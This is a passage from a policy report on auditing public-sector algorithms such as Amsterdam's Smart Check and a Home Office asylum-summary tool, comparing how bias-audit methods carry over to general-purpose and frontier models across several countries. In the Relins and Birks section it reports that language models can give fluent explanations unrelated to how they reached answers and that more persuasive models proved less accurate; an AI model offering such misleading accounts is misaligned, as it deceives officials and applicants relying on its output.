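Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, who approved the project.

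The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected in March 2022, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response but carried on.

After the first version failed the bias test, the data scientists reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more and others less. The model then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register listed the bias analysis as an advantage of its approach.

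In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The city dropped the model that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

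The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, but with 1,600 applications, the number of wrongly flagged people in each group may have been small enough for chance to play a part.

The model failed, but the audit worked because the city kept measuring and found that the test before launch had given the wrong answer. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others, but it then went back to relying on the caseworkers.

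### The same steps on a case summary

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews is a general-purpose model used for a single task. An auditor might want to know whether it works less well for some nationalities than for others.

| Step | Welfare fraud model | Model that summarises interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Define an error | A flag on a correct application | Needs a written standard for false or missing facts |
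| Collect the results | One score per person | Somebody must read each summary against its transcript |
| Compare groups | Calculate the rates | Calculate the rates, and also compare the wording |
| Find the cause | Change one input and rescore | Change one detail in the transcript and summarise again |
| Correct the model | Reweight the training data | Change the instructions or the supplier |
| Check it in use | Repeat on live cases | Repeat on live cases and after every model update |

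The Home Office completed the first two steps in its pilot. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The third step is missing. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), nobody knows how these errors were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity.

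Testing whether summaries are faulty more often for one nationality than another would be laborious but possible. If the rates were 6% and 12%, an auditor would need about 350 summaries from each nationality to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per transcript, one person could read all 700 in 20 weeks.

Counting errors would miss subtler bias, because a summary can be accurate in every detail and still make one applicant sound evasive and another frightened. Rotterdam's copying method can help detect this bias. The auditor changes the applicant's gender in a copy of the transcript, has the model summarise both versions several times and compares the language.

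Researchers already measure bias in free text. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies of gender bias, 15 of which found it. In one, GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters about men than in those about women. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* examines the same problem in care records, which language models already summarise in Britain and the United States. Studies that find bias are probably easier to publish, so the review is better evidence that researchers can measure bias than of how common it is.

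Nationality would be harder to swap than gender because an asylum seeker's whole story depends on it. An Eritrean's account of military service, for example, makes little sense if the country is changed to Iran. The auditor would have to rewrite the case, and then could not be sure which change had affected the summary.

The old method fails when an agency needs to correct the model. Amsterdam had its own training data and could reweight it. The Home Office does not have the data its supplier used, so if it finds a bias, it can rewrite its instructions to the model, switch to another model or stop using the tool.

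### Relins and Birks's argument

Relins and Birks think the difficulty is much deeper. They argue that building a narrow model forces its makers to do much of the safety work, because they can't produce the model without defining the task, collecting examples with known answers and counting the errors. Anyone can give a general-purpose model a new task by writing an instruction, so that work becomes optional.

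They argue that four safeguards fail as a result:

- Accuracy has no settled meaning for an analysis in prose, which can mislead by omission even if each fact in it is right.
- Bias moves from countable errors into the language, for example when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed".
- Explanations become unreliable, because a model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.
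- Accountability weakens because the text is persuasive. They cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

They also reject the two usual remedies, expert review and human checking. Expert review needs agreed criteria, methods and past findings, which they say do not yet exist for these models. Human checking works for a risk score because the official adds knowledge that the model lacks, but to check a summary properly, the official has to read the original, which cancels the time saved.

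The asylum tool's pilot supports this last point. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*. When asked how the Home Office would stop faulty summaries from reaching officials, a minister replied that it had designed the tool on the "Human in the Loop" principle (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). But in the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials saw them, so it could not show whether officials would catch the errors themselves. Even with those summaries removed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information.

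If every sentence in a summary linked to a passage in the transcript, an official could check the summary's statements more quickly. The links would not reveal omissions, and one missing threat or arrest can decide an asylum claim.

Relins and Birks are less convincing on accuracy. An agency can define a standard for one task, as the Home Office did, and get a usable error rate. Relins and Birks anticipate this objection, arguing that a tool built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose however narrow it looks. That is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes, but it doesn't make the test meaningless. The standard does involve some judgement, as Amsterdam's labels did.

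Relins and Birks also make narrow models sound easier to control than the Dutch ones were. Smart Check had a defined task, labelled examples and measured errors, and it still behaved differently in use. Rotterdam ran a poor model for four years while its bias script went unused. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow models have a bad record in criminal justice, but argue that the failures could at least be found. The Dutch cases support this, though failures were found only where somebody looked for them.

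They recommend using a narrow tool wherever one will do the job, and pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have methods for testing them on specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough and could suspend a tool if its model changed. AISI has the technical expertise for this role but not the authority or remit.

### What frontier evaluators do

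Frontier evaluators avoid much of the difficulty of judging prose by setting tasks with a checkable result. AISI's Inspect is free, open-source software for running such tests. The evaluator supplies the tasks and scores the model's attempts, which often involve tools such as a command line. In a hacking test, the score can depend on whether the model retrieved a file from a protected computer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect.

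Shared methods and experienced testers exist for testing dangerous abilities. Relins and Birks are right that this expertise does little to help a police force choose a summarising tool. They also note that AISI itself says evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

Like a bias audit, an Inspect test runs a system on prepared cases and counts the results. But a bias audit measures how a system treats ordinary people on average, while a test of dangerous abilities measures the most a model can do. One successful break-in proves that the model can hack, but ten failures may only mean that the tester gave it poor tools. Such a test also has no groups of applicants to compare, so none of the rates in Amsterdam's table has an equivalent.

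Inspect might also help audit government AI systems. An auditor could load pairs of altered interview transcripts into it and rerun the comparison after each model update. People would still have to set the standard and check a sample of the scores. AISI is unlikely to take on this work because the government currently limits its remit to security risks from advanced AI.

### Skills that depend less on the technology

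Independence matters for any kind of software. Amsterdam's officials and paid consultants approved Smart Check, while the people it would have scored opposed it. The Participation Council objected mostly on principle and did not predict how the pilot would fail, but it had no stake in the project's success.

Outside auditors have trouble getting access to both government algorithms and general-purpose models. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected environments where outsiders can evaluate a model without exposing its confidential details. The two arrangements solve similar problems, though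 nothing indicates that one inspired the other.

Documentation carries over to general-purpose models, along with its weaknesses. Kuehnert and colleagues trace the GovAI Coalition's form for AI suppliers to model cards, short reports on a machine learning model's uses and limits. Companies leave out details because they fear lawsuits and competitors, whatever kind of model they sell.

Incident review mostly examines what people knew and did, so it needs little adaptation. The inquiries into Robodebt and the Medicare breach both had to establish who knew what, when they knew it and why nobody acted. But Australia's review of the breach drew its lessons from cyber security, and a hacking investigation also requires specialists who can read an AI agent's logs.

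Testimony from affected people is valuable when auditors have someone to interview. Interviews with Rotterdam residents who had been investigated helped the journalists decide which profiles to test. An asylum applicant would be the best person to notice that a summary had left out an arrest, but the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool. A model that might help someone build a weapon has no victims to interview yet.

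### The British assurance industry

Britain hoped that private companies would do much of this checking. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, set out a plan for an industry of auditors and certifiers. At the time, a few firms were starting to sell checks for bias, robustness and data protection, mainly to customers worried about their reputations. The centre wanted a "thriving and effective" industry within five years, by 8 December 2026.

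The AI assurance industry has grown. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies, which employ about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent auditors are a fairly small part of this total, which also includes companies that check their own AI. The roadmap says that the quality of the industry's services is unclear and that auditors struggle to get information from the companies they examine. It also cites a report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

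The government decided to start by creating an AI assurance profession. In June 2026, a consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began work on a voluntary code of ethics and lists of the skills and information auditors need. An assurance industry already exists, but *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the trade body techUK, a consortium member, says the profession to deliver credible assurance "does not yet" exist. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is working on accreditation for firms that certify how an organisation manages its AI, but such a certificate would provide little evidence of what a particular model can do.

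A policy that began with checks for bias and data protection has shifted its funding towards frontier models, which is a modest carry-over. In 2024 the technology department awarded just over £500,000 to four teams developing bias audits for health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. The £11 million fund announced in the 2025 roadmap is for tools to deal with the risks of highly capable AI. AISI also contributes to the programme's work on measurement, according to techUK.

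There is much less evidence that the same firms and people audit both government algorithms and frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI as part of an industry that grew up around AISI and the 2023 safety summit, which suggests a new branch of auditing rather than bias auditors who retrained. They credit that industry with 12,500 jobs, but the government's figure covers the whole assurance sector. Neither they nor the roadmap mentions an auditor who moved from benefits algorithms to frontier models.

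Some campaigners have moved on to general-purpose models. Foxglove, which helped to end the visa sorting tool, now criticises the errors in the asylum summaries. It is skilled at finding out what a department is doing and challenging it, and it can do both without testing the model.

In the table below, a method transfers whole if an auditor could use it on a general-purpose model almost unchanged.

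| Method | Transfers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Whole | Amsterdam's own advisers approved Smart Check, and Relins and Birks want independence for general-purpose models too |
| Checks on staff access and supplier contracts | Whole | The Court of Audit's questions do not depend on the type of software |
| Tests run on the owner's premises | Whole | Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests, and AISI and Anthropic piloted secure enclaves |
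| Incident review | In part | Inquiries can reconstruct decisions in the same way, but need specialists to trace an agent's actions |
| Supplier documentation | In part | GovAI forms cover chatbots but often omit details of testing |
| Error rates by group | In part | The Home Office measured errors in summaries overall, and hacking tests have no groups to compare |
| Changing one characteristic at a time | In part | It worked in Rotterdam and suits gender in free text, but nationality is hard to isolate |
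| Testimony from affected people | In part | It shaped the Rotterdam tests, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no witnesses |
| An official checking each output | In part | Officials can verify what a summary includes, but finding omissions means reading the transcript |
| Reading the model's own rules | Not at all | Smart Check was open to inspection, while a language model's stated reasons are unreliable |
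| Reweighting the training data | Not at all | Amsterdam had its own data, and an agency that licenses a model does not |

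## Comparing the countries: does a scandal predict later oversight of frontier models?

Auditors can borrow a method from another country, but each government had to decide for itself whether to set up an institution to use it. Among the five jurisdictions, those with the worst scandals do not now have the strongest oversight of frontier models, which suggests that the scandals did not drive those decisions.

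| Jurisdiction | Scandal | Body that followed | Budget trend | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 281,000 A-level grades lowered, then withdrawn | AISI, with separate origins | Rising | None yet, amendment pending | Voluntary, lost for 17 days in 2026 |
| Netherlands | Some 26,000 parents treated as fraudsters, cabinet resigned | Algorithm department at the AP | Falling for the AP as a whole | Held by the EU | Tests public versions only |
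| Australia | Unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people | AI Safety Institute, with separate origins | Small, with a larger role promised | Promised for 2027 | Promised |
| United States | About 34,000 false fraud findings by Michigan's software alone | CAISI, with separate origins | Uncertain, bills pending | State laws on disclosure and incidents | Voluntary |
| European Union | None of its own | AI Office | Rising, 38 more posts requested | Evaluation, fines and recall | Doubtful before release |

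Australia billed more people than any other government in the table, and in late 2026 it still had no law on frontier models. The Dutch cabinet resigned over its scandal, but the watchdog set up afterward cannot give orders to OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU institutions have the strongest powers but had no benefits scandal of their own.

The European Commission has the legal power, while AISI has the early access, so any ranking of the five would depend on which matters more.

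The division of powers explains some of the pattern better than the scandals do. EU member states left the supervision of model developers to the Commission, so countries that had scandals have the same role as those that did not. In the United States, the false fraud findings were in Michigan, but California and New York passed the frontier laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which gave its legislators a reason to act that Michigan's lacked.

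### Countries with an institute and no comparable scandal

Japan and Singapore each set up an AI safety institute in 2024, although neither had an algorithm scandal on the scale of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare affair. France also has an institute, and all three countries were founding members of the international network of such institutes that November. A country therefore did not need such a scandal to set up an institute or join the network.

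Denmark had a controversy but was not a founding member of the network in its own right. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists the Gladsaxe model, a child welfare system that Denmark decided in 2018 not to pursue. Denmark is a weak test because this case was much smaller than the others. The Netherlands is a better example of a country with a major scandal and no frontier institute of its own, though the Commission represents both countries in the network.

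This comparison covers too few countries to show whether scandals make an institute more likely, though it can disprove a simple rule. Three of the five countries with a scandal or controversy have an institute (Britain, the United States and Australia). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten countries besides Britain have one. If those ten include the United States and Australia, the other eight got one without any of the scandals in the table.

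Whether eight countries with an institute is a lot depends on the comparison group. If the group is 40 wealthy countries, 20% have an institute, compared with 60% of the countries that had a scandal, so scandals look like a strong predictor. If the group is 13 countries with a serious AI industry, 62% have an institute, and scandals don't help predict which countries have one. Both group sizes are illustrative, but either choice of group would be defensible.

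Scandals and institutes could also occur together because of wealth, without one causing the other. Exposing a bad algorithm takes investigative reporters, lawyers and independent courts, and testing a frontier model takes scientists and computing power. Rich democracies tend to have all of these. The institutes that Britain helped to set up are not independent cases either.

### Why governments cancelled their systems

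A scandal could also do damage that a table of institutions would not show. After the exam scandal, Britain's statistics regulator warned that officials might abandon useful software out of fear. If they do, governments may lose the staff who understand such software.

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. In 2020 they searched news reports and official documents and asked researchers and campaigners for examples. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They then studied 12 closely, including SyRI, MiDAS and Robodebt, and interviewed 23 people.

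| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

A system could have several factors, and the average was 2.4 with the study's two rarest categories included. The 19 cases of legal action include nine votes by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, so at most ten were lawsuits or formal complaints.

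Doubts about performance were the most common factor, which suggests that governments did not mostly act on reflex. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited an independent review of its predictive policing software and used the findings when it decided to stop using it.

Redden and colleagues recorded whether officials or politicians were concerned about performance, which may not have been measured in all 31 cases. A minister facing protests may find it convenient to say that the software did not work.

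The 18 pre-emptive bans and moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, are the most likely to have been reflex reactions, because those governments had few or no results of their own. Even so, the city bans followed years of campaigning, and researchers had already shown that the software misidentified women and people of colour more often than white men. In another 31 cases, governments stopped a system already in use, and some of them acted too slowly. Robodebt, for example, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

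The study only partly addresses the regulator's worry, because its method is more likely to find cancellations that somebody noticed. It would usually miss tools that departments shelved quietly, and it could not find projects that officials never dared to propose.

### Government use kept growing

The American federal inventory suggests how many government AI systems may end quietly. FedScoop reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and had retired roughly 9% of them. That is about 320 retired uses in one government, more than five times as many as Redden and colleagues found across all the countries they studied. Some were probably trials that had finished, or tools that agencies had replaced with newer ones.

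The number of AI use cases reported by federal agencies has risen fast. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69% above the 2024 figure and five times the 2023 figure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise since 2024 at 105%, because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, accounts for only part of this increase. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 11 agencies whose reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, while all other uses rose from 539 to 828, or by 54%.

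The inventory is a crude measure because agencies report their own uses, not always consistently, and a translation aid counts as much as a fraud detector. It also leaves out the Defense Department. Adoption might have been even faster without the scandals, and most of the American ones involved state or city governments. But the federal count probably would not have grown fivefold in two years if American officials had become generally afraid of algorithms.

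### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some critics believe that governments are adopting more algorithms while paying less attention to the harm those algorithms do, and they blame the interest in catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. It holds that a focus on unlikely disasters takes talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised people, who must then wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

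Others have extended the argument to legislation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) urges governments to turn their attention to job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) warns that licences and computing thresholds, depending on their design, may protect established laboratories from smaller rivals. On that view, a law like SB 53 or the general-purpose chapter of the AI Act could take up legislators' time while helping the companies it regulates.

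*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

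In the first experiment, the headlines about human survival raised participants' belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, but the smaller one could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

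One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years. A participant can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

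Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that critics have not shown that it draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the critics' argument step by step. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, for example, but a critic would still have to show that talk of extinction made them prominent and that their prominence draws attention away from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger more often strengthens than weakens concern about others.

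Research papers give a rough idea of how specialists spend their time. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on AI safety | 34 | 1,282 |
| Papers on AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

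Safety research did not replace ethics research, which nearly quadrupled and slightly increased its share of all papers. But ethics fell from 90% of the two fields' combined output to 49%, and it made up only 4.2% of papers at the technical conferences in 2025. Silva and Oduro side with the critics. They found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and they fear that safety research's narrow view will become the standard for evaluating all AI.

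The detailed counts suggest that the academic growth of ethics and safety research did little to help the officials who have to check a benefits system or a frontier model. Only 25 of 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about AI in the public sector, where the scandals occurred. Only 11 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, which is what a body like AISI does. Both figures miss work that appears outside these conferences, including much of what companies and institutes publish.

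The two groups of researchers mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the fields compete for attention and funding, but they also found shared concerns, such as transparency and weak governance, on which the fields could work together.

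In Britain, there is no sign that AISI and the data ethics centre competed for staff or money. Legislative time is a more likely bottleneck, since a parliament can pass only so many bills in a year, but the record is mixed. The EU covered government algorithms and frontier models in one law and later postponed the part on benefits, grading and visas, while Australia went years without passing a law on either.

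### Rules for companies and rules for the state

A survey of 135 countries suggests another reason why government algorithms get less regulation. For *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) had researchers in each country collect evidence of laws, policies and official activity between November 2023 and September 2025. They found that 58% of countries had a framework on AI transparency, but only 18% required the government to disclose its own algorithms, and only 26% had a framework for buying AI responsibly. Adams and colleagues conclude that states increasingly regulate AI in the market without accounting for their own use of it.

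Self-interest seems to be a simpler explanation for this gap than distraction by catastrophic risk, and it would apply even if nobody worried about frontier models. Distraction doesn't explain the gap well because 49% of the countries had a framework for training public servants in AI, so governments were thinking about AI in their own offices. But they were much more willing to train staff than to publish a list that journalists and lawyers could use against them.

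The Index also scores each country out of 100 for how it governs AI in public services. The score combines a government's rules and programmes, its arrangements for involving civil society groups in AI policy, and general conditions such as access to public information, so rich democracies tend to score higher.

| Country | Major scandal in the first table? | Score for AI in public services |
|---|---|---|
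| France | No | 78 |
| Norway | No | 74 |
| Canada | No | 71 |
| Netherlands | Yes | 68 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 65 |
| United States | Yes | 62 |
| Japan | No | 57 |
| Australia | Yes | 54 |
| Singapore | No | 29 |
| Average of all 135 | | 31 |

All four countries with a scandal score well above the average, but so do most of the wealthy countries without one. Australia, which had a scandal, scores below Japan, which did not. That is not what we would expect if scandals led governments to control their own software. Singapore has a frontier institute but a low score, which suggests that a government can take up model testing without being especially open about its own systems.

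The scores measure rules better than practice. Adams and colleagues praise the Dutch algorithm register as an example of disclosure, although the register has large gaps.

They also lower a country's overall score if they find credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries. The Netherlands lost 10%, the maximum and the same as China, and came fifth. The published scores imply that it would have come first without the deduction.

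The deduction is based on how many kinds of misuse researchers could document, not how many people were harmed, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two governments. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may look worse because their misuse is easier to find. The Netherlands has a public register, experienced campaigners and reporters who have spent years investigating official algorithms, so it may have lost some points because of better scrutiny.
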